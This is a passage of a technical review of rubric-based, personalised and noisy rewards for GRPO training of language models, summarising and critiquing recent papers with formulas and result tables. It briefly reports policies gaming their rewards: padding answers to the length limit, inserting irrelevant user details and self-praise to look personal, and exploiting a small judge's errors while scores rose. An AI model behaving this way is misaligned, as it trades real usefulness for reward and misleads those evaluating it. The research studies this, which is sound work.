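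*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) draws new criteria from comparisons between answers during training. *DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics for a research assistant that searches the web and cites sources for its claims. A complete rubric for this kind of work is hard to write in advance because some important facts may turn up only during the search.

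*AMARIS* (2026) keeps part of the rubric fixed, including basics such as correctness, and has a model revise the rest. The model must keep the list short, stay within a limit on the total reward, and avoid drastic changes while training is going well, which could destabilise the policy. One of its sample notes concerns a criterion for wit that needed tightening because it encouraged sarcasm.

Changing the rubric makes progress harder to measure. If the average reward falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the answers may be worse or the criteria may be harder. GRPO still works as long as the same criteria apply to every rollout in a group.

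### When the policy marks its own answers

Ye and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,000 HealthBench prompts without a separate judge. The current version of the policy marked its own answers against the doctors' criteria. On HealthBench's 1,000 hardest prompts, with GPT-4.1 as grader, the model scored 14.7% before training. It reached 44.6% when a frozen copy of the starting model did the marking and 50.0% when the policy marked its own answers. Self-marking also made each training step 25–35% faster, with half as many processors.

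Before training, the policy gave its own answers a score of 28.8%, about twice what GPT-4.1 gave them. GRPO cancels inflation that applies equally to every answer to a prompt, and the policy's agreement with doctors' marks didn't decline during training. But Ye and colleagues also found that answers grew until they reached the length limit and became less concise, clear and readable. This kind of over-optimisation is a general problem with rubrics. Here, the doctors' criteria mostly reward content, and a longer answer has more chances to include it.

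### Graded rubric scores against a binary reward

Rubrics can give GRPO a signal when a pass-or-fail reward gives none, because two failed answers may still meet different criteria. Bansal, Amer and colleagues tested this in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (October 2026) by changing only the reward between GRPO runs. A small model rewrote questions so that a search system would find better documents. The binary reward was 1 if the results contained the answer and 0 otherwise. A graded search score gave more credit when the answer appeared higher in the results and when the rewrite kept the question's meaning.

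For the rubric, experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria, and a judge scored each as 0, 1 or 2. The reward was

$$R = a\,R_{\text{search}} + (1-a)\,R_{\text{rubric}},$$

with $a$ set to 0.85, 0.70 or 0.55. Before training, they also measured how many groups of eight rewrites would get differing rewards:

| Reward | Groups with differing rewards | Answer among the top three results |
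| --- | --- | --- |
| Original question, no rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Binary | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and rubric ($a = 0.85$) | 44.6% | 74.0% |

Results with the full reward were 6 points higher than with the binary reward, but only 2 points higher than without rewriting the question. The graded search score accounted for most of the increase in usable groups, but on its own it only brought results back to the level without rewriting. The rubric added few usable groups but improved the results, so its benefit probably came from what the criteria measured. All three values of $a$ gave similar results, and two judges not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher with the rubric.

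Despite the paper's title, the questions had known answers, and the rubric supplied at most 45% of the reward. The experiment therefore better supports adding a rubric to a checkable reward than using a rubric alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, also describes rubrics as a complement to checkable rewards, and as a substitute where none exist.

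### Whose criteria and whose weights

Rubrics work well for requirements that someone can state in advance, such as a peanut allergy or a ban on certain jokes. They also leave room for different good answers, because a criterion such as "tells a story about the couple" doesn't specify which story. But two wedding speeches that meet every criterion get the same reward, even if one is moving and the other is dull. A trainer can add "is moving" to the list, but the judge then has to make the same subjective decision that the rubric was supposed to break into simpler ones.

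Rubrics make disagreement between people harder to see. When a user asks whether a city should cap rents, the rubric may include "makes a clear recommendation" or "presents both sides without taking one". Judges could agree on whether a response meets either criterion, but that would show only that the criterion is clear, not that users want it.

The weights can hide a disagreement even when everyone accepts the criteria. Suppose the groom's family gives the joke about his first marriage a weight of 4 and his friends give it 2. Both groups would mark the two speeches identically on every criterion, but the family would prefer the first speech and the friends the second. Choosing 4 sides with the family, while averaging the weights to 3 gives both speeches the same score, 10/13.

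## Personalisation: combining answer keys, judges and user-specific baselines

A trainer doesn't have to side with the groom's family or his friends if the policy knows which of them is asking. In the earlier rent example, 60 out of 100 people want a recommendation and 40 do not. A policy that treats everyone alike can satisfy at most 60 of them, while one that knows each person's preference could satisfy all 100. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Correctness to Preference*, prove the general version. If $z_u$ is the probability that user $u$ prefers the first of two answers, then

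$$\mathbb{E}_u[\max(z_u,\,1-z_u)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}_u[z_u],\,1-\mathbb{E}_u[z_u]).$$

The left side is the success rate of a policy that picks the better answer for each user, and the right side is the best possible rate for a policy that gives everyone the same answer. The two are equal only if no two users lean in opposite directions. The proof assumes that the policy knows every $z_u$. In practice it has to work out people's preferences from what they have said before, and the trainer needs a reward that depends on the user. (Matching the spread of opinion in a whole population is a separate aim.)

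### A dataset of indirect preferences

PersonaMem-v2, which Jiang and colleagues released in December 2025, has 1,000 simulated users. GPT-5 wrote a detailed profile for each and more than 20,000 preferences in total. Some preferences fit a stereotype of the person's background, some contradict it and some are neutral. GPT-5 then turned each preference into a conversation of two to six turns in which the user wants help with something else, such as a translation, and reveals the preference in passing. The researchers joined each user's conversations into a history of up to 32,000 tokens. Some users later change their minds or ask the chatbot to forget something, and some paste in messages that other people wrote.

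Each question adds a new request to the end of a user's history. In the multiple-choice version, the policy chooses from four reasonable replies, only one of which suits that user. For a weekend plan, the options might be four good outings, but only one avoids the pollen that the user once mentioned in an email. In the open-ended version, the policy writes its own reply and a judge checks it against the preference stored with the question.

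GPT-5 also filtered the questions, with several votes on each check. It rejected a question if a chatbot could answer it correctly without the history, if the correct option didn't reflect the user's preference, or if a wrong option did. It also rejected unnatural text, such as a reply whose opening words labelled it as the answer. Only about 30% of the questions passed, leaving 18,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 5,000 for testing.

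The first check guards against a common weakness of multiple-choice tests, that the correct answer can be guessed from cues in the options. It may miss some of these cues because GPT-5 hadn't been trained on these questions. A policy trained on 18,000 of them could learn patterns in how GPT-5 words correct options. Testing the trained policy without the histories would show how much of its score comes from these patterns.

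OpenAI's models did poorly on the questions. Averaged over all the models tested, accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fit a stereotype, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for those that contradicted a stereotype, so the models seem to have relied partly on stereotypes. When they had to separate the user's preferences from somebody else's, accuracy was 17.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options. Extending the histories to 128,000 tokens with unrelated maths and coding conversations made no significant difference, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was interpreting the hints rather than finding them.

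### Training on keys and a judge

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with 300 steps of supervised fine-tuning, then about 500 steps of GRPO with eight rollouts per question. For 80% of the questions, the policy chose an option, which a rule checked against the answer key. For the other 20%, it wrote a reply, which three copies of GPT-5-Chat scored. None of the test users appeared in training.

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
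| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Chat, no extra training | 45.6% | 46.2% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, reading the whole history | 53.8% | 56.0% |
| Trained Qwen3-4B, reading only its own notes | 55.2% | 60.7% |

A small trained model therefore beat GPT-5-Chat, a much larger untrained one, but GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, did better than GPT-5-Chat. The paper reports 40–55% for the GPT-5 models, so the trained model may have had little or no lead over the best of them. All the models in the comparison date from 2025, so the results are little evidence of how current models would do.

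In the last row of the table, the model never sees the whole history at once. It reads the history in eight chunks of at most 5,000 tokens and keeps notes of at most 2,048 tokens. If $C_i$ is chunk $i$, $M_i$ the notes after reading it, $q$ the request and $\hat{y}$ the reply, then

$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_8, q).$$

The same model, $f_\theta$, writes the notes and the reply. It takes notes without knowing the request, so it has to predict which details will matter. Only the reply earns a reward, and GRPO assigns the reply's advantage to every version of the notes that led to it. A good reply can therefore reinforce a useless note, but over many questions useful notes should lead to good replies more often. Users could read and correct their notes, which for one user record a mild pollen allergy and a liking for walks by the river. The reply needs only a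 sixteenth of the input, although the model still has to read the full history once to write the notes.

### Why the mixture did best

Jiang and colleagues also trained the model on each kind of question alone, with the same total number of samples. Compared with the mixture, training on answer keys alone lowered the open-ended score by 13.1 points. Training on judged replies alone lowered the multiple-choice score by 18.2 points and, more surprisingly, the open-ended score by 3.7 points. They hypothesize that answer keys give a stable reward, while the policy learns more about conversation from judged replies but with a less stable reward.

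A simpler explanation for the two large drops is that each test used a format the policy hadn't been trained on with GRPO. Similarly, the Baidu policy trained only on answer keys had no GRPO training in writing full answers.

The 3.7-point drop is better evidence for the hypothesis, because training and test used the same format. The policy trained only on judged replies was trained on writing with five times as many prompts as the mixed policy, but did worse at writing. With 5,000 test questions, the choice of questions alone would rarely produce a gap that large, but another pair of training runs might give a different gap.

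Unstable judging could explain the gap, but so could judges that are too lenient. A reply that suggests five outings for five kinds of people may pass because one of them suits the user, whereas a multiple-choice question makes the policy choose one. Averaging three judges would not remove this bias, because all three would share it. A trainer could distinguish the two explanations by having the judges score the same replies repeatedly. If the verdicts change, the judging is unstable, and if the judges keep accepting replies that cover every possibility, they are too lenient. The experiment also tried only three mixtures (all keys, 80% keys and no keys), so 80% may not be the best proportion.

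### GPT-5 as writer, filter and judge

GPT-5 generated the users, conversations and questions, and filtered the questions. GPT-5-Chat then scored open-ended replies in both training and the test. The policy may therefore have learned to exploit GPT-5-Chat's scoring biases, and the test would have counted this as better personalisation.

This probably explains only a small part of the lead over GPT-5-Chat. The trained model led by 9.8 points on open-ended questions and by 8.2 points on multiple-choice questions, which need no judge. The judges also checked each reply against a recorded preference, which leaves less room for bias than a general quality score. And if GPT-5-Chat rates its own style more highly, that would have helped the untrained model.

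A bigger uncertainty is whether real people reveal their preferences the way GPT-5's characters do. Every character has a list of preferences, and GPT-5 wrote each conversation to contain a hint about one of them. Real users may give no hints, or conflicting ones.

### Users whose rewards differ in scale

Some users are easier to please than others. Suppose the policy's replies to a user who wants short answers score 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, while its replies to a user who wants technical detail score 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35. If a trainer compared all six scores with their average of 0.55, every reply to the first user would count as good and every reply to the second as bad. The update would then depend mostly on which user was asking, and only slightly on which reply suited that user.

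Standard GRPO avoids this problem, although papers on personalisation often attribute it to GRPO. The algorithm samples each group for one prompt, which includes one user's history, so each user's replies get advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The problem appears only if a variant averages rewards over several users.

GRPO can still treat users unequally in other ways. If the policy almost always or almost never pleases a user, then in many of that user's groups all responses get the same score. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences when a user's scores barely vary. Three recent methods change the baseline, which could affect both cases.

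### P-GRPO: a running average for each cluster of users

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar tastes. For each cluster $p$, software keeps a running mean $\mu_p$ and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ of all rewards so far. The advantage is

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

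The P-GRPO paper uses an example with 0-or-1 rewards to argue that P-GRPO treats clusters more equally. Three clusters have pass rates of 90%, 10% and 50%. Under GRPO, the average size of an advantage for pass rate $\rho$ is $2\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which gives 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. P-GRPO gives exactly the same numbers in this example, although the paper presents it as the remedy for this imbalance. P-GRPO uses a cluster's long-run mean, $\rho$, and standard deviation, $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, which are also the values that GRPO gets from a large group.

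The methods differ when some prompts within a cluster are easier than others. Wang and colleagues show that

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_p}A_i + \frac{\mu-\mu_p}{\sigma_p},$$

where $A_i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are GRPO's advantage, mean and standard deviation for the group. Take a cluster with a long-run mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Replies that score 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 get advantages of −0.25, 0 and 0.25, much smaller than GRPO's ±1.22. This is useful when differences that small are mostly noise. On an easier prompt, replies that score 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85 get 1.25, 1.50 and 1.75, so even the worst of them becomes more likely. Raising every reply in a group by the same amount gives the policy little guidance about which to prefer, and over many groups the effect mostly cancels.

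The main experiment used film recommendations. The policy saw a person's age group, gender, occupation and recent films, and chose the next film from four options. The film that the person actually watched next served as the answer key. The researchers sorted people into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
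| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| P-GRPO, random clusters | 72.0% | 18.4 points |
| P-GRPO, one cluster for everyone | 73.0% | 10.1 points |
| P-GRPO, ten clusters | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The control with random clusters removed almost all of the gain, so sensible clusters do seem to matter. Assigning only half of the labels at random left accuracy at 74.3%, which suggests the clusters don't need to be very precise. But the gap between clusters was only slightly smaller than with GRPO, so there is little evidence that P-GRPO helps the worst-served users in particular. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because elsewhere the paper gives accuracies of 63.8% for GRPO and 65.8% for P-GRPO in what appears to be the same comparison.

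In P-GRPO, a user's cluster affects only the baseline, so clustering by age and occupation need not encourage the stereotyping that PersonaMem-v2 revealed. If a 60-year-old programmer likes cartoons, the replies that choose cartoons still get the reward.

The writing experiments are harder to interpret. Their rewards measured overlap and similarity with a reference text, which are poor measures of quality in open-ended writing. Two judging models compared P-GRPO's texts with GRPO's, using three versions of the instructions. P-GRPO won 50–56% of the comparisons for song descriptions and 67–75% for book reviews. In the book-review task, the clusters were star ratings and the prompt stated the rating. The policy was therefore learning to write a review to match a given rating, so the test had little to do with individual readers' tastes.

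Wang and colleagues also used MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, to check whether training had damaged the models' general knowledge. Qwen3-8B scored 71.29% before training and between 71.23% and 71.31% after training on the different tasks. Gemma-2B started at 57.27% and lost between 0.01 and 0.60 percentage points. The models therefore lost little or no factual knowledge through this kind of personalisation. The researchers didn't test models trained with ordinary GRPO, so the results don't show that P-GRPO preserves knowledge any better. MMLU also doesn't measure writing.

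### PARPO: a running baseline for each user

Zhang and colleagues propose PARPO (personalized anchor reward-decoupled policy optimization) for agents that use tools such as calendars and online shops. If two users want a day out in Tokyo, one may prefer museums and the other anime shops, but both need a route that works. PARPO therefore calculates two advantages and adds them with fixed weights. The first is GRPO's usual advantage, based on a score for general quality. The second is based on a score for how well the plan suits the user.

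For this second advantage, software keeps a running mean $m_u$ and variance $v_u$ of each user's past scores, giving recent ones more weight. If $\bar{r}$ is the average of the current group and $\gamma$ is a constant, the baseline and the advantage are

$$b = \max(\bar{r},\; m_u - \gamma\sqrt{v_u}), \qquad A_i^{\text{personal}} = \frac{r_i - b}{\sqrt{v_u}}.$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and a user's past plans averaged 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If three new plans score 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the baseline is their average, 0.8, and the advantages are −1, 0 and 1. If they score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the baseline is 0.6 and the advantages are −3, −2 and −1. All three plans become less likely, because this user usually gets better ones. The formula keeps the baseline from falling far below the user's usual score. (The paper describes the opposite, that it keeps the baseline from rising too far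 above it.)

The researchers tested PARPO on ETAPP, a benchmark with 16 simulated users and everyday tasks such as scheduling and shopping. They also gave the policy a memory of skills that had worked for similar users and tasks. To measure what each part contributed, they removed or replaced one at a time:

| Version of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Judge's score |
| --- | --- |
| Complete system | 0.7708 |
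| GRPO instead of PARPO | 0.7225 |
| Two advantages, no running baseline | 0.7247 |
| No score for suiting the user | 0.7208 |
| No memory of skills | 0.7006 |

Nearly all of PARPO's gain over GRPO came from the running baseline for each user, and calculating two advantages added almost nothing by itself. This result supports the main idea, but the paper's theoretical argument against GRPO assumes that GRPO pools rewards from different users.

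Another result raises doubts about how precise these comparisons are. Part of the reward came from a small model that predicts a user's tastes, with one component for the user's own interests and one for the influence of popularity. Removing the whole model lowered the score by only 0.010, but removing either component alone lowered it by about 0.05. A single component may give a skewed picture of the user, which could be worse than using no model. But differences of this size may also come from chance variation between training runs.

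Fifteen experts rated replies to 20 of the tasks without knowing which system had written each one. They gave PARPO the highest average score, with its largest lead on relevance to the user. Their ratings are useful independent support, but 20 tasks is a small sample, and the commercial models compared, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were already old.

### PR2: comparison with an answer that ignores the user

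Personalising can make an answer worse, for example by mentioning a user's old question about vegan baking in advice on fixing a bicycle. *Learning to Reason for Multi-Step Retrieval of Personal Context* (Amirizaniani, Salemi and Zamani, 2026) presents PR2, which is designed to teach a policy when to use personal information. The policy can search the user's past questions any number of times while it reasons. In one example, a user asks how many papers a postdoctoral researcher should expect to publish. The policy searches for the user's field, finds an old question about jobs for mathematicians, and suggests one or two papers a year.

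Each training group contains five such answers. A frozen copy of the starting model also answers the question without any information about the user, and the same judge scores all six answers against a list of points that matter to this user. If $r_0$ is the score of the non-personalised answer, the paper gives the advantage of a personalised answer as

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - r_0 - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the five personalised scores. The stated aim is to reinforce personalised answers that beat the non-personalised one, but the formula doesn't do this. Suppose the five answers score 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and the non-personalised answer scores 0.4. Ordinary GRPO gives advantages of −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41. The formula subtracts another 2.83 from each, so even the best answer gets −1.41, although it beats the non-personalised one by 0.3. Using $r_0$ as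 the baseline in place of $\mu$ would match the stated aim, and would give −0.71, 0, 0.71, 1.41 and 2.12. If the researchers instead took $\mu$ as the mean of the differences $r_i - r_0$, the extra answer would cancel out and leave ordinary GRPO.

The reported effect is nevertheless large. These are average scores on LaMP-QA, a benchmark of personal questions about the arts, lifestyle and society:

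| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma3-4B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No personalisation | 0.336 | 0.378 | 0.375 |
| Search-R1, an earlier search method, with GRPO | 0.441 | 0.467 | 0.451 |
| PR2 without the non-personalised answer | 0.439 | 0.474 | 0.446 |
| PR2 | 0.481 | 0.526 | 0.495 |

Without the extra comparison, PR2 does about as well as Search-R1, so the comparison seems to account for the entire gain. But the printed formula subtracts the same amount from every answer in a group, which doesn't change which ones the policy should prefer. That makes the gain hard to explain, so the training software may have used a different formula.

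The gain also depends on how many past questions PR2 reads per search, a setting unrelated to the advantage. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.526 with the usual three, but only 0.459 with one and 0.467 with five, no better than Search-R1. The same judge gave the rewards and scored the test, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences.

### How well reward models predict individual taste

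These methods can adjust a user's scores, but they can't correct a reward that doesn't match what the user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well existing reward models and judges recognise individual preferences. It used 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user and with a list of points that user cared about. Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that covered the points and another that avoided them. A reward model is correct if it ranks the first answer higher.

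The highest score in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, compared with 50% for guessing. It came from Gemini-3-Flash, which had also written the answers. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored between 67% and 72%. Larger models weren't reliably better. Reward models trained specifically for personalisation scored between 49% and 68%.

In the main test, however, the models saw only the question and the answers, and nothing about the user. Their scores therefore measure how well one person's preferences can be guessed from what people generally like. The preferred answers were also somewhat better in general quality, with people rating them between 4.89 and 4.97 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55. A reward model could pick many of the right answers from that difference alone.

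Adding the user's past questions to the prompt lowered the reward models' accuracy. Most reward models are trained on pairs of answers without such a history, and they have to infer from old questions what the user wants now. Ma and colleagues then trained a separate model to turn the history into a short list of criteria. With this list, accuracy recovered and often rose above the level reached without any user information. Someone training a model with GRPO could likewise give the judge a personal rubric instead of a long history.

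The researchers also tested whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well it trains a policy. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and by the quality of the policies trained with each using PPO. The rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. For two older personalised benchmarks, the correlations were 0.03 and 0.14. The paper calls the new benchmark's correlation strong, but with only six models it could easily arise by chance.

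### Answers that only look personal

*Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows how two reward models with similar accuracy can train very different policies. One was an ordinary reward model with 14 billion parameters. The other was a judge of the same size that writes a critique before scoring helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness, weighted 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. On a benchmark of personalised answers, the ordinary model preferred the right answer 78.7% of the time and the judge 80.6%.

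The researchers used each one to train a 7-billion-parameter policy with PPO and compared its answers with GPT-4o's. The win rates are adjusted for answer length:

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reward model | 51.8% | 995 tokens |
| Judge with critiques | 59.5% | 409 tokens |
| Judge with critiques, plus revised answers | 64.1% | 447 tokens |

With the ordinary reward model, the policy learned to mention the user's details whether or not they mattered. In one example, a robotics manager wants a restaurant near a trade fair. The answer mentions the manager's car, compares the restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors, and ends with a note praising the answer for considering the user's job and diet. Such additions raised the reward and made answers sound personal without making them more useful.

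In the third version, the policy revises its answers in response to the critiques, and training uses the original answers and some of the revisions. The total number of answers stayed the same, so the extra gain didn't come from more samples. Choosing the revisions at random worked better than choosing those with the highest rewards (64.1% against 57.0% when training used half of the revisions). Zhu and colleagues suggest that the policy also needs examples of unsuccessful revisions.

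It is less clear why the judge worked better than the ordinary reward model. Zhu and colleagues credit the critiques, which the judge writes before scoring an answer. But the judge was also trained on extra data from GPT-4o-mini, including separate scores for naturalness, which GPT-4o-mini was instructed to lower for robotic or wordy answers. The shorter answers may therefore have come from an explicit penalty for wordiness, which a trainer could also add to an ordinary reward model.

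## What random errors in the reward do to training

Random errors in the reward don't always do much harm. In the earlier dinner example, training still favoured the better advice. The damage depends on how often errors occur, how close the answers are in quality, and whether the same error recurs each time the policy gets the same prompt.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

Suppose every answer is either good or bad, and a judge accepts or rejects it. The judge accepts a bad answer with probability $a$ (its false-positive rate) and rejects a good one with probability $b$ (its false-negative rate). Good answers then earn $1-b$ on average and bad ones earn $a$, so the difference between them is

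$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts good and bad answers equally often.

GRPO subtracts the group's average, which leaves the difference unchanged, and then divides by the standard deviation. If a share $g$ of the answers is good, the judge accepts a share $q = g(1-b) + (1-g)a$ of them all. In a large group, the expected gap between the advantages of good and bad answers is therefore

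$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{good}] - \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{bad}] = \frac{J}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}},$$

a formula that Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use to predict how noisy training will turn out. With error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 and half the answers good, $J$ is 0.7, $q$ is 0.55 and the gap is about 1.41. Without errors it would be 2. The same error rates cost more on prompts where good answers are rare or very common:

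| Good answers | Gap without errors | Gap with errors | Share of gap left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.33 | 1.58 | 47% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% |
| 90% | 3.33 | 1.86 | 56% |

In the first row, two thirds of the accepted answers are bad (18 out of every 27). GRPO still favours good answers on average, because the judge accepts 90% of them and only 20% of the bad ones.

### When noise slows learning and when it reverses it

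Rad and colleagues use the gap to model how the share of bad answers to a prompt, $p$, changes during training. In the simplest version, with one kind of good answer and one kind of bad,

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ sets the direction. If $J$ is positive, bad answers gradually disappear. If it is zero, nothing changes systematically, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. In this model, a judge with a $J$ of 0.5 leads to the same result as a perfect one but takes about twice as long.

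They tested the model by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no drift penalty. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped some of the results at random. They repeated each setting five times:

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved at first attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
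| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model solved about 12.8% before training, so the direction of change matched the theory. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they don't show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up. The collapse in the last row is much faster than a $J$ of −0.1 would suggest. Rad and colleagues suggest this may be because a failing policy writes answers that exceed the length limit. The software gives these answers a reward of zero, which adds false negatives.

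With $J$ at 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This contradicts the paper's theory of late training, which predicts faster learning when the judge never rejects a good answer, although the paper presents the result as support. A better explanation is the gap in average advantage between good and bad answers early in training. If every problem had a success rate of 12.8%, this gap in a large group would be 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In groups of eight, where often every answer gets the same reward, the gaps are about 0.75 and 0.60, so false positives still leave the weaker signal. A judge should therefore be strict on tasks that the policy usually fails.

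A drift penalty can make the loss from noise permanent. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with a fixed penalty, noise lowers the accuracy at which training settles, because it weakens the effect of the reward but not the penalty for moving away from the starting model. By their formula, with error rates of 0.2 and 0.1 and a penalty coefficient of 1, a policy that starts with 30% good answers would stop at about 65%, compared with nearly 100% without noise. With the coefficient of 0.04 from *DeepSeekMath*, the loss would be negligible.

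### How much noise training tolerates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 rollouts per prompt and three unit tests per problem. In their main experiment, they sometimes inverted every test result in a group at once, so that passes became failures and failures became passes. They decided at random each time a prompt came up. The table gives the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, using each run's best result:

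| Groups inverted | Tests passed |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 48.7% |
| None | 90.0% |
| 10% | 89.4% |
| 20% | 89.6% |
| 30% | 88.0% |
| 40% | 81.7% |
| 50% | 59.9% |

Inverting the rewards of a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is $(1-2p)$ times the correct one, so at 20% it has the right sign and 60% of the correct size. At 50% the test results carry no information, but the model still improved, probably because the researchers left a penalty for missing code blocks intact. The results at 20% are uncertain because, in a comparison at fixed points late in training, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. That interval covers only variation between runs on the same 90 problems.

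Whole-group inversion is also an unusually mild kind of error. A judge that misjudges only some of the speeches changes their order within the group. If one of eight speeches is good and the judge also accepts a bad one, the good speech's advantage falls from 2.65 to 1.73, and the bad one gets the same advantage. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of individual rollouts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 86.4%, compared with 85.4% when they inverted individual tests. Each figure comes from only two runs, but a second model showed a similar pattern.

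El Mansouri and colleagues trained models on maths with Dr. GRPO while flipping the rewards of individual answers, and the drop in accuracy varied widely between models. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, Qwen3-4B scored 39.5% on the MATH benchmark, compared with 52.2% without noise. Llama-3.2-3B lost less than 2 points with the same noise (51.0% against 52.8%). Whether training tolerates 20% or 30% noise therefore depends on the model, the task and the kind of error.

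### Errors that come back every time

In all these experiments, the errors were random and independent of each other. A wrong answer key, by contrast, rewards the same wrong answer every time the question comes up in training.

*Spurious Rewards*, an influential 2025 paper, seemed to show that even rewarding incorrect answers hardly matters. It reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect answers to maths problems came within 5 points, on the MATH-500 benchmark, of the same model trained on correct ones. The effect depended on the model family, and similar rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models. The paper's explanation was that training brought out ways of reasoning that Qwen had already learned.

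Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, then checked the supposedly incorrect answers and found that at least 16% were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise an equivalent form. When trained on only the truly wrong answers, the same model scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct ones, and no better than a model rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box. Training with random integers as answer keys left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting score.

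Even 10% wrong answers lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, and accuracy fell further as the share rose. The model had generated the wrong answers itself, so it could easily reproduce them. Its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct answers, so someone monitoring only the reward would have preferred the wrong answers as training data.

Human errors had similar effects. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples used to train models to turn questions into database queries. Five models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original 600 than when trained on the corrected set.

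This problem doesn't show up in average error rates. If half the answer keys are wrong, $J$ is close to 1 on half the questions. On each of the other questions, the rule rejects every correct answer and accepts one particular wrong one, so $J$ is negative if the policy sometimes gives that wrong answer. More training therefore strengthens right answers to some questions and wrong answers to others.

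Real judges' errors fall between the two kinds. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score later fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, as one would expect if the policy had learned to exploit consistent errors.

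### Graded scores and near ties

When a judge gives graded scores, an error doesn't simply turn acceptance into rejection. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, write each score as true quality plus a random error:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

If the errors have variance $\tau^2$, the scores in a group have variance of about $\mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$, and standard-deviation scaling does not distinguish between the two terms.

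Suppose a judge scores poems out of 10 with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.5 points. If the true quality of eight poems has a standard deviation of 1.5, error accounts for 10% of the variance in their scores. If that standard deviation is only 0.1, error accounts for 96%. GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which is about 1.58 for the first group and 0.51 for the second, so an error of the same size counts about three times as much among the nearly identical poems.

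Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, calculate how often such errors reverse the direction of an update. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, an answer whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group's average gets an advantage with the right sign with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}}{\sqrt{1-1/G}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\tau^2}.$$

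Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For groups of eight poems and the same judge, the formula gives:

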